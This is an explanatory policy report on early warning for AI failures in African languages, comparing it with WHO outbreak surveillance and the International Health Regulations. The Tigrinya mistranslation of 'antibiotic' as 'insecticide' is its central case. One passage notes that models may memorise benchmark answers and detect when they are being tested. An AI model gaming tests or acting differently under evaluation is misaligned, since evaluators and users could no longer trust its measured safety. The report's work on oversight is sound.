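# Early warning of AI failures in African languages: what the WHO's disease surveillance network can and cannot teach

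## What is proposed for African languages, and why compare it with disease surveillance?

An early warning system for artificial intelligence (AI) would show that an AI system is doing harm, or is likely to, while there is still time to act. In August 2025 a group of researchers and practitioners, most of them at African institutions, proposed one for the African continent in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). They made it the fourth of five recommendations and attached to it sets of tests for more than 25 African languages. Health authorities have worked on a similar problem for decades. They need to learn quickly, from patchy reports, that something dangerous has appeared in one country and may reach others. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates much of that work, partly through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN),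 a partnership of institutions. The question is how much of that experience would help someone building a warning system for African languages.

Segun and colleagues start from the premise that Africa has almost no AI safety work. Of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of government and civil society activity, only 11 showed any effort on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI systems. Only Kenya was active in all three areas the index examines: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government.

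### What the recommendation asks for

The proposed system would monitor the whole continent for fake content made with AI and for large-scale use of AI to manipulate public opinion. It would detect deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio that pass for real) and coordinated disinformation in real time on social media, messaging and radio. Language software would flag inflammatory narratives in languages that few people monitor, such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and image recognition would catch fake pictures before they spread. The system would warn journalists, community peacebuilders and the authorities. The episodes Segun and colleagues have in mind include AI-altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election and AI-generated hate speech during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia.

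The proposed tests judge whether the detectors are accurate, fair and effective across languages. A detector that caught most incendiary posts in English but few in Oromo would do badly. This is a narrower purpose than the recommendation's title suggests. A reader who sees "benchmarks for 25+ African languages" will probably think of checking whether ChatGPT gives safe answers in Yoruba.

The proposal is a sketch, a little over a page long. It does not list the 25 languages, name an operator or set the confidence level a detector must reach before a warning goes out. Segun and colleagues do not compare it with the WHO's disease surveillance network, so the weaknesses of that comparison should not count against their proposal.

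### One failure, traced to its source

A large language model, or model, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example. In training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, which makes it very good at writing fluent sentences but less reliable at writing true ones. A test suite, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets for training or testing models. Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, is low-resource even though it has between seven and nine million speakers.

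The example people now quote most readily is also from Tigrinya. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, writes that machine translation has rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". She took the case from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed. The panel took it from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), who found the error themselves and reported it in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*.

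They assembled 500 English sentences for each of two languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. Half came from health information on the WHO's website and half from the discharge notes of a Boston hospital. They put the sentences through Google Translate, a translation service rather than a chatbot, because doctors are known to use it when no interpreter is available. Native speakers then judged whether each translation kept the meaning and rated the clinical risk of its errors on a scale that ran up to "life threatening". A physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

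In Tigrinya, "antibiotic" was consistently translated as "insecticide" in both kinds of text. According to one translated discharge note, the hospital had given the patient insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to swallow. Nigatu and colleagues rated this mistranslation life-threatening. The Tigrinya translations also changed smallpox to syphilis and gonorrhoea to diabetes.

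No patient received that note. The error occurred in a researchers' test, but neither the panel nor Orembo mentions this, and a reader of either could easily think it happened in a hospital. Nigatu and colleagues also chose sentences that were likely to cause problems, based on their medical vocabulary and how much they differed from the original after being translated into the target language and back. The share of dangerous errors in their sample is therefore not the share an ordinary user would encounter. The study does show that a widely used service made a dangerous mistake in a predictable way, and that a small team that knew the relevant languages could find it.

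The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it could. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the monitor is its public tracker of such events. The antibiotic error is a test result, so it counts as a hazard until someone shows that it harmed a patient.

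### Three things "early warning" can mean

Segun and colleagues use the phrase to mean software that monitors posts and broadcasts and raises an alarm when it detects a fake or a disinformation campaign. It is meant to catch harm caused by people who use AI to deceive others.

Early warning can also mean testing models regularly. For example, an evaluator keeps a test suite in Hausa, runs it on every new version of the models that Hausa speakers use, and warns those speakers when a version scores lower than the last or below an agreed minimum. Another form of early warning is collecting reports of failures from the people who encounter them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe this as gathering information about events that affect safety or rights.

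The African plan includes model testing, incident tracking and content monitoring, but it only calls content monitoring "early warning". It recommends an African AI Safety Institute, which would test models developed on the continent and seek the computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign ones. A proposed yearly African Union forum would track incidents in an annual report.

The rest of this report is mainly about testing and reporting. A system that scans public posts for deepfakes would miss the antibiotic error, because nobody intended to deceive anyone and the bad sentence would appear in a private exchange involving a nurse, a phone and a patient. Content monitoring also raises the question of who may act on an alarm about speech. Segun and colleagues themselves note that Nigeria's government asked Twitter in 2022 for the access it needed to delete posts it considered inappropriate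 or hostile to the government. The history of outbreak detection offers little guidance on that question, but a good deal on how to count failures consistently and confirm them.

Testing and reporting are also both necessary, because each can find failures that the other misses. A patient whose note recommends insecticide may notice that something is wrong and might tell someone. But Nigatu and colleagues also found a note in which "strict non-weight bearing" had become "strict weight bearing", which tells a patient to stand on a leg that must carry no weight. Because that sounds like sensible advice, the patient has no reason to complain, and only a test by someone who can see both versions will find the error. Tests, however, find only the problems that somebody thought to check for. The United Nations panel adds that models sometimes memorise the answers to published tests during training,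 and may detect when they are being tested.

### The comparison

In disease surveillance, it takes a series of separate jobs to get from a first report to a response. The table lists each job next to its nearest equivalent for AI.

| Disease surveillance | AI failures in African languages |
|---|---|
| A clinician reports an unusual illness | A user reports a wrong or harmful answer |
| A case definition: the agreed criteria for counting an illness as a case | A definition of failure: the agreed criteria for counting an answer as wrong or harmful |
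| A laboratory tests a sample and confirms the case | An evaluator repeats the request and confirms the failure |
| A government notifies the WHO under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding agreement on health threats that cross borders | A user, researcher or developer files an incident report |
| The WHO assesses the notification and alerts other countries | No present counterpart |

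If a nurse in Tigray had spotted the word "insecticide" in a real discharge note, her complaint would fill the first row. Nigatu and colleagues have shown what is needed for the next two rows. They took a scale of clinical risk from earlier research, had qualified people apply it, and sorted the errors into six categories of their own. They did this once, for two languages and one service. Another team testing Hausa or Wolof could choose a different scale, and nobody could then say which language was served worse.

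The error was described in conference proceedings in November 2025, then in the United Nations panel's report the following July, and then in Orembo's article. Publishing the error this way is different from warning the clinics that use Google Translate, and no international body has the job of warning them. The panel finds no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions and only limited coordination between them. Its own mandate is to assess evidence, and it has no power to receive alerts and pass them on.

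An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues for a dedicated AI organisation modelled on the WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chatham House, a London think tank, makes the more modest suggestion that the UN's existing office for digital technologies could draw up protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for states to agree on a treaty.

The empty cell matters more for African countries than for the countries where the large developers are based. Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when it is used in particular institutions and languages. A model can pass every safety evaluation in the country where it was built and still fail in a Kenyan clinic. Governments that cannot test an imported system depend on evidence from elsewhere, and that evidence seldom covers African languages.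 A country without a laboratory is in a similar position during an outbreak, and the international health system has had to find ways to help such countries.

### Who has already borrowed from epidemiology

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats AI failures somewhat like diseases. A rise in incident reports can mean that a technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have started paying attention. Epidemiologists have the same problem with case counts, so Abraham and colleagues borrow their methods. They correct for late reports, divide by a measure of use and adjust for media interest. They then place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They warn that "no evidenced occurrence" may only mean that nobody is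 looking, so a lack of incident reports in a language does not show that no failures have occurred.

Abraham and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions, which gave them official records to check against. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press coverage, gave them 75 incidents over more than ten years, reported after an average delay of 170 days. The phases inferred statistically from these incidents matched those from the official crash records little better than chance, with an agreement score of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts who read the same data did better, identifying shifts that the statistical method missed.

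If press-based reports fail for self-driving cars in California, they are unlikely to do better for AI failures in Tigrinya. California also publishes the miles that self-driving cars cover. The equivalent for African languages would be the number of medical translations that people request in each language, but the United Nations panel notes that AI companies have no common standard for analysing how people use their products. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, another paper that draws on epidemiology, includes an "Unclassifiable" category for harms whose trend nobody can establish. Most failures in African languages would probably belong there for now.

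In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) draw on the IHR to ask when an AI incident should set off an international response. The IHR require countries to notify the WHO of even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. Gomez and colleagues likewise list automatic triggers, which cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a developer's loss of control over its system. They assess other incidents through a sequence of questions about severity, spread across borders and whether the damage can be undone. Of the ten cases they tested, five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response.

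The antibiotic error is on no automatic list, so under this scheme it would trigger an alert at most unless a victim was confirmed. Part of the reason is that reporting rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. Gomez and colleagues note from their own results that some harms are instead "standing conditions", present all the time at a low level across many people. A mistranslation that recurs whenever somebody types the word fits that description well. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tolerable level and raising the alarm when the harm departs from it, but this requires someone to measure the normal level first.

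Both teams worked largely within one programme, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, so their agreement that public health is a good model is weaker support than agreement between two separate groups would be. Neither team took its cases from African languages, and no known proposal models incident reporting for those languages on disease surveillance.

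## How did the WHO's outbreak network begin, and how does an alert pass through it?

In the 1990s the International Health Regulations (IHR) obliged governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had reason to delay even those reports, because news of an outbreak can reduce trade and keep visitors away. In 1994 reports of plague in the Indian city of Surat caused panic before the facts were clear. Residents fled, and other countries restricted travel and trade with India. The WHO set up a public health intelligence unit that year, according to a history of the field by Morgan (2025), a WHO official. In 1995 Ebola spread around Kikwit, in what was then Zaire, for months before laboratories identified it.

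### Rumours, and a way to check them

The first new tool was an email list, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED), which Stephen Morse, Jack Woodall and Barbara Hatch Rosenberg started in 1994. Anyone could subscribe for free, and expert moderators screened the messages. A doctor with a strange case could now alert colleagues abroad without going through a health ministry.

Canada's health department introduced the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in 1997. The software scanned some 600 sources, including the main news wires, newspapers and biomedical journals, so it did not rely on people sending in reports. By the mid-2000s it ran around the clock in seven languages, though human analysts still had to sort the results, as *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France* (2007) points out.

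Both tools produced rumours as well as facts, so in early 1997 the WHO began a routine it called outbreak verification. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how it worked. A small team in Geneva read the incoming reports and picked out events that might matter internationally. An event qualified if it caused serious or unexpected illness, could cross borders, could disrupt travel or trade, or was likely to need outside help. The team then emailed the WHO's regional offices, which asked the country's health authorities about the event. The WHO sent the results in a confidential weekly list to about 800 subscribers, including health ministries and aid organisations.

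In its first two years the team listed 246 outbreaks, 43% of them in Africa. Unofficial sources such as the media, email groups and aid organisations were the first to report 71% of all the outbreaks. They were first more often than official sources in every region, even for the three diseases that governments had a duty to report. Only two of the 246 outbreaks turned out to be unfounded. The team had already discarded most of what it received, so this is weak evidence about rumours in general, but it does show that a few people with good criteria could turn rumours into a reliable list.

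The 71% figure dates from the late 1990s, and later evidence is consistent with it. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) found that the WHO's own reports were the first public notice of only a third of outbreaks in that period. Local authorities announced some of the others, so the remaining two thirds did not all come from unofficial sources. *Rumors of Pandemic* (Madoff and Brownstein, 2010) reported that health authorities at every level were by then routinely monitoring informal sources.

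Epidemiologists distinguish two kinds of disease surveillance. In indicator-based surveillance, clinics and laboratories count defined conditions and report the numbers on a schedule. Event-based surveillance collects and checks signals from outside that routine, such as news stories, rumours and calls from clinicians. *EventEpi* (2020), a paper on software for event-based surveillance, also lists school attendance and weather as possible sources. Event-based surveillance can be much faster because it doesn't depend on a new illness appearing in the routine counts, but someone has to check each signal. For AI, running a Hausa test suite on every new model would be indicator-based surveillance, while a nurse's complaint about the word "insecticide" would be an event-based signal.

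Grein and colleagues also noted that news media and search engines do not cover all languages equally. This matters for African languages because a system that scans the news will miss outbreaks that people discuss only in a small language. Nobody knew how many important outbreaks went unnoticed outside the places where they happened. The WHO has since tried to narrow this gap by monitoring radio. Morgan describes software that transcribes FM and online stations, with speech recognition adapted for African languages, and lists South Sudan and Tanzania as the places to use it. If the software works, the quality of speech recognition in those languages will affect how soon the WHO hears of an outbreak.

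### The founding of GOARN

Many organisations sent teams to outbreaks in the 1990s, but nobody coordinated them, according to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). From 26 to 28 April 2000, the WHO brought 121 people from 67 institutions to Geneva, where they agreed to form GOARN. In *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues (2014) describe a "network of networks" whose members are institutions, not individuals. The WHO supplies the secretariat, and a steering committee of partners sets the direction. In October 2000, GOARN helped respond to a major Ebola outbreak in Gulu, in northern Uganda.

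### From a news story to a team on the ground

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how the WHO handles an alert today. Analysts in Geneva and six regional offices look for signals every day of the year. Their main tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system launched in 2017 that gathers news, social media posts, government websites and expert forums. They also receive emails from partners and field staff. When a government notifies the WHO directly, the WHO treats the matter as an event immediately, without sorting it first.

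Everything else goes through triage. An analyst compares the report with other sources and past trends, and consults specialists in the disease. The analyst can discard the report, watch it for up to two weeks or treat it as a signal that needs checking. South Korea's disease control agency, which also uses EIOS, collected 99,945 items in five months of 2023, according to *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (2025). Of these, 2,844 met the criteria for a signal, and 425, or about one item in 235, proved to be events that might threaten South Korea.

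To verify a signal, the WHO can send a formal request to the national focal point, an office that every government must keep reachable at all times under the IHR. Its staff in 147 countries and territories can also ask the ministry informally, and the WHO can check the signal through its own contacts while it waits for the government's answer. Once somebody has confirmed the signal, the WHO calls it an event and assesses the risk by considering how badly it could affect health, whether it could spread abroad or lead to travel or trade restrictions, and whether it is unusual. More worrying events get a deeper assessment, which rates the likelihood and severity of the consequences for the country, the region and the world. The WHO then informs governments through a closed website and, for some events, the public through its *Disease Outbreak News*.

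Hamblion and colleagues illustrate these steps with an invented cholera outbreak. An analyst finds a news story about deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of a country. Cholera is rare there and the death rate is high, so the analyst passes the story to the WHO's country office, which confirms it with the ministry the next day. The deeper risk assessment takes two or three more days. These are the times the WHO aims for when everyone cooperates, but real outbreaks have often taken much longer.

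WHO staff do nearly all the work of detecting, checking and assessing, and GOARN's partner institutions become involved mainly when a country wants help. *Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) describes what happens next. The affected country and the WHO work out which specialists are needed, and a request goes out to a contact person at each partner institution, who looks for suitable staff and offers them. The WHO selects and briefs the experts, who usually stay four to six weeks and work with the national authorities. Their employers keep paying their salaries and find someone to cover their normal duties.

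GOARN chiefly lends experts, while finding and checking alerts depends on a paid, permanent staff. A copy of the network for AI would therefore not have found the antibiotic error in Tigrinya on its own.

### SARS: quick science after a late start

The emergence of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in southern China was the network's first worldwide emergency.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | Start of the outbreak, as China later acknowledged |
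| 10 February 2003 | A ProMED message asks about deaths from pneumonia in Guangzhou |
| 11 February 2003 | China reports 300 cases and 5 deaths to the WHO |
| Late February 2003 | An infected doctor travels from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infects residents and international travellers |
| 12 March 2003 | The WHO issues a global alert |
| 16 April 2003 | The WHO announces that a new coronavirus causes the disease |

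China reported the SARS outbreak 87 days after it began, and one day after the question on ProMED. The global alert came 29 days later, after travellers had carried the virus out of Hong Kong. SARS eventually reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost an estimated 30 to 100 billion dollars, according to McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

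After the alert, the WHO quickly linked laboratories in several countries into a virtual network that shared findings as they came in, and five weeks later the laboratories had identified the cause. Other groups of specialists shared findings in the same way on how the disease spread and how to treat it. GOARN sent teams to mainland China, Hong Kong, Vietnam and Singapore. Salmon and Effler count 78 deployments, 56 of them by people from outside the Western Pacific, the WHO region that includes all four places.

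International collaboration therefore worked well once everyone knew there was something to investigate. It could do little during the first three months, when the people who knew most were in one country and the WHO could not make its government share information. That failure prompted the revision of the IHR, which took effect in June 2007. Like that government, AI developers have information that outsiders lack, because they see how their models behave in private conversations.

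### What the network has, and what it lacks

By 2014 GOARN had 153 partner institutions and 37 further networks, and had carried out 137 missions to 79 countries and territories. It now has more than 310 partners. Salmon and Effler count 3,635 experts sent to 184 operations in 118 countries and territories by the end of 2024. The WHO's anniversary figures differ slightly, with 3,645 responders and more than 175 emergencies in 114 countries. The experts worked about 121,000 days in total, roughly 33 days each.

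GOARN has no laboratories of its own, so it borrows them from partners. When Ebola struck Gulu in 2000, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up a field laboratory in a local hospital. During an outbreak of the related Marburg virus in Angola in 2005, Canada's public health agency ran a mobile laboratory at the centre of the outbreak and the CDC ran another in the capital. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the two laboratories' results agreed closely. Borrowing worked in these cases because wealthy partners had the equipment and were willing to send it.

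The network also has no legal powers. Every mission that Mackenzie and colleagues describe began with an invitation or request from the country concerned, and the health authorities there agreed the terms in advance. A government that denies an outbreak can therefore keep GOARN out. Partners also lost the WHO's weekly verification list, which the WHO stopped sending out because the revised IHR implied that it should keep such reports confidential. In an earlier survey of the list's readers, 70% named it as their first source of news about a particular event. Partners now receive alerts and requests for help through a shared website, but they have no special access to what governments tell the WHO in confidence. Governments may report more freely if they trust the WHO to keep their reports confidential, but then fewer people learn what they have reported. Anyone who asks AI developers to report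 failures will face the same trade-off.

The third weakness is funding. The WHO raises much of GOARN's money, and the partners cover a large part of the real cost by voluntarily paying their staff's salaries. Mackenzie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that financial pressure had made it hard for the steering committee to meet as often as before. Salmon and Effler doubt that voluntary contributions can sustain a very large or long response.

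Those doubts have become more pressing. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and left a year later. In May 2025, member states approved a budget of 4.2 billion dollars for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed. American experts had been important to GOARN. Between 2000 and 2024, the CDC supplied 38 of the 408 deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific, more than any other institution except the WHO's own regional office, which supplied 39.

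GOARN's members are institutions, not countries, so parts of the United States could join after the country had left the WHO. California, Illinois, New York State and New York City had joined by February 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*). Washington later became the fifth state health department to join, according to the Washington State Hospital Association (WSHA). These departments bring expertise and contacts, but they cannot replace a national government's contribution to the WHO's budget.

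The clearest evidence of how the network has fared since then comes from the Western Pacific. WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026) reports that the network had 94 partners there by September 2026, up from 77 at the end of 2024, and that they had supported nine experts on six missions so far that year. Partners in the region had made 226 deployments in the previous 24 years, or about nine a year, though much of that total came during a few big emergencies. The network there has evidently not collapsed, but these numbers cannot show how the network has fared in Africa or how many American experts would otherwise have gone.

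### Has detection become faster?

In 2010 Chan and colleagues published a study of 281 outbreaks that began between 1996 and 2009. For each one they worked out when the first patient fell ill or sought care, when somebody discovered the outbreak and when the public first heard of it. The median delay was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. One of the researchers later wrote, in a comment on MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008.

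Kluberg and colleagues extended the study to 2014, for a total of 347 outbreaks. Median delays over the whole period were 20 days to discovery, 32 to public communication, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to publication by the WHO. Discovery continued to get faster, but the gains were smaller than in the first study. Africa had more than half the outbreaks and the longest median delays, at 27 days to discovery and 43 to public communication, compared with 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific. African outbreaks were discovered sooner over time, but the time to public communication barely changed.

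The sample excludes outbreaks that nobody found or that the WHO never published, so the true delays are probably longer. Two of the study's authors also had a stake in the subject, since Madoff worked for ProMED and Brownstein for HealthMap, another service that gathers outbreak news online.

Outbreaks were discovered sooner after the revised IHR took effect in June 2007, but the new rules cannot be the whole cause. Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after that date and reported an "84% reduction" in the delay to discovery, which overstates their result. Their hazard ratio of 1.84 means that an outbreak still undiscovered on a given day was 1.84 times as likely to be discovered that day after the change as before it. If that daily chance stayed constant during an outbreak, the typical delay would have fallen by about 46%. When they repeated the comparison with other dividing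 years, they found the largest difference in 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Governments may have prepared for the rules early, and the rules may have helped to sustain the improvement.

The case for crediting GOARN is even weaker. Its teams usually arrive after somebody has discovered an outbreak, so the delay before discovery is a poor measure of their work. Over the same years, internet use spread, SARS prompted governments to improve their systems, and most countries became richer and better educated. McAlarnen and colleagues found shorter reporting delays in countries with a freer press and more internet users. No study has compared similar countries with and without access to the network.

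An external review in 2011 judged GOARN capable and effective in its first nine years, but the network's own steering committee had commissioned the review. Salmon and Effler call the network "highly effective" and cite the number and growth of its deployments, but they acknowledge that they did not assess what the deployments achieved.

It is also hard to show that earlier detection saves lives. The author who commented on MDedge thought it intuitively likely but saw no evidence yet to prove it. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (2013) finds that quicker testing in California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week in the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The virus had already spread through Mexico and the United States by then, so containment would probably have failed anyway. Without international communication, the world might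 have taken much longer to recognise the pandemic, but the paper calls that effect "impossible to quantify".

### Seven days, one day, seven days

A newer approach is to check each outbreak against a standard. Under the 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day and complete seven early response actions within seven more days. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the community. The WHO has since adopted the target in its general programme of work.

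*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Three national studies followed in 2026. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues) covered Liberia, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues) covered Thailand, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* covered Cambodia.

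| Study | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response completed in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Liberia, January 2024–June 2025 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |

The rows cannot be ranked fairly against one another. Officials in the five-country study chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, and they judged their own performance. Mpox accounted for 61% of the Liberian events, so that result largely reflects how well the country handled one disease it was already looking for. The Thai study included events with only one of the three delays known, so its percentages may not all cover the same events. All the figures measure the performance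 of national health systems, not of GOARN.

They are more useful for finding out where time is lost. Bochner and colleagues asked officials what had slowed each stage. Of the 41 obstacles to detection that officials named, 25 were in health facilities or communities. The most common, with 12 mentions, was that health workers did not know of the disease or did not suspect it. Where detection went well, the most common reason was that health workers suspected the disease or knew the criteria for a case. In October 2026, WHO set a goal that every country should be able to detect a new threat within 24 hours by 2030 (WHO 2026), but faster software in Geneva will not achieve that if health workers do not know what to look for when they see the first patient.

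## What must countries report under the International Health Regulations, and do they?

The IHR determine whether a country must tell others about a suspected case of a dangerous disease. The 1969 version required countries to report only the diseases on a list, which had shrunk from six to three by 1981. Governments had no duty to report a new disease, however deadly, so China broke no reporting rule when it kept quiet about SARS in late 2002.

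The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, replaced that approach in 2005. The new rules bind 196 countries and cover "all events which may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". *IHR Brief 2* explains that the duty to report extends beyond infectious diseases to events of any origin, which could include a chemical leak or a contaminated medicine. The rules can therefore cover threats that nobody foresaw when they were written, but officials must now judge which events to report instead of matching a disease to a list.

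### Annex 2, step by step

Annex 2 of the regulations is a flow chart for deciding which events to report. Governments must notify the WHO of even a single case of any of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Officials must always work through four questions for some other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and for any other event that might matter internationally, even if nobody knows the cause.

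1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO.

Suppose 14 children in one town develop kidney failure within ten days, and six die. All 14 had taken the same brand of cough syrup, which the manufacturer also sells in two neighbouring countries.

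| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | Yes | Six of 14 children have died |
| Unusual? | Yes | Healthy children rarely develop kidney failure, let alone in a cluster |
| Could spread abroad? | Yes | Shops in two other countries sell the syrup |
| Travel or trade restrictions? | Probably | The neighbours are likely to ban the syrup |

The first two answers are enough to require notification. Annex 1 gives officials 48 hours to assess the report, and Article 6 gives them 24 hours from the assessment to notify the WHO. If the report reaches the health ministry at nine on Monday morning, the notification is due by nine on Thursday morning at the latest. If there were only two sick children, no deaths and no suspect product, the answers would be debatable. In such cases, Article 8 encourages governments to consult the WHO before they have enough information to complete the flow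 chart.

The harm in this example crosses borders because a company sells the same faulty product in several countries, not because a virus spreads. A faulty AI system would reach those countries the same way.

The deadlines apply only after a report reaches national officials. Local clinics and district offices must pass on what they know "immediately", but no rule can set a deadline for recognising a disease. A compilation by WHO (2023) shows that India, the United States and New Zealand wanted to write the 48-hour limit into Article 6 and count it from when the national focal point receives the information. Russia and Malaysia made a similar proposal. The 2024 amendments left the limit in Annex 1, among the abilities each country must develop.

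### Who sends the notification, and what the WHO can do without one

Countries notify the WHO through a national focal point, but that office may not make the final decision. According to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies the WHO of a disease on the mandatory list. It must still send the notification within 24 hours of confirming the case, and it can discuss a strongly suspected case with the WHO before laboratory tests are complete. A similar sign-off could delay notification in a country whose ministers worry about tourism.

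The 2005 rules also made it harder for a government to keep an outbreak secret. Article 9 lets the WHO act on reports from other sources, such as the news media, although it must first try to verify them with the country concerned. Under Article 10, the government has 24 hours to reply with the information it has. The WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases this way, from a public notice by the health authorities in Wuhan that it picked up on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day, and China sent some on 3 January.

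The WHO's Director-General decides whether a notified event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), after consulting the affected country and normally taking advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The affected country can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone its meeting, and the Director-General can declare a PHEIC over the country's objections. The declaration comes with temporary, non-binding recommendations on matters such as border screening and travel. These expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

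### How consistently officials apply the questions

The WHO commissioned a test of Annex 2 soon after the rules took effect. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent short descriptions of ten invented events to 193 national focal points and asked which required notification. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 replied. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of the experts agreed on it.

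The results use two standard measures of medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Here, a true case was an event that the experts would notify the WHO about.

| Experts' verdict | Number of events | Focal points that agreed (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 5 | 82% | 76–91% |
| Do not notify | 4 | 51% | 42–60% |
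| No agreement among the experts | 1 | – | – |

The typical focal point identified four of the five notifiable events but correctly ruled out only two of the other four. Officials agreed about obvious dangers, such as a SARS-like pneumonia that was killing health workers. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue cases, because Annex 2 does not define how large a rise must be to count as serious. They had the most trouble with the question about international spread.

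About 64% of officials also departed at least once from the rule about two yes answers, and the departures affected 15% of all decisions. Departing from the rule seems to have helped. If officials had notified every event they had given two yes answers, the typical focal point would have cleared only one of the four non-notifiable events and would not have caught significantly more of the notifiable ones. Officials were too quick to answer yes to the individual questions, and their overall judgement corrected some of the errors. Haustein and colleagues recommend more worked examples and clearer definitions, which would also be sensible advice for anyone defining AI failure for evaluators in several countries.

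Haustein and colleagues point out that false alarms matter little while notifications are few. The larger problem, which their survey did not cover, is that officials who would notify too many invented events were evidently notifying too few real ones. A WHO audit from the same period found that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Invented events are easier to notify because the facts are already gathered and notifying them has no consequences. Respondents may also have thought that an unnecessary notification looked better than a missed one. The WHO funded the study and employed two of the researchers, but the results reflect poorly on its flow chart.

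### Ebola in West Africa

The first known patient in Guinea's Ebola outbreak, a small boy in the village of Meliandou, fell ill in late December 2013. *Understanding Ebola* reports that on 24 January 2014 the head of the local health post told district officials about five rapidly fatal cases of severe diarrhoea. Investigators thought the disease was cholera, and bacteria in the patients' samples seemed to confirm it. By 1 February an infected relative of the boy had carried the virus to Conakry, the capital. Guinea's health ministry raised the alarm on 13 March, 48 days after the health post's report.

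During those weeks, health workers mistook Ebola, which they had never seen, for a disease they knew, and nobody was hiding an outbreak. *Learning from Ebola Virus* reports that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières became suspicious because the reports often mentioned hiccups, which are common in Ebola but do not fit cholera. French laboratories identified the virus within about a week of the ministry's call, and the WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

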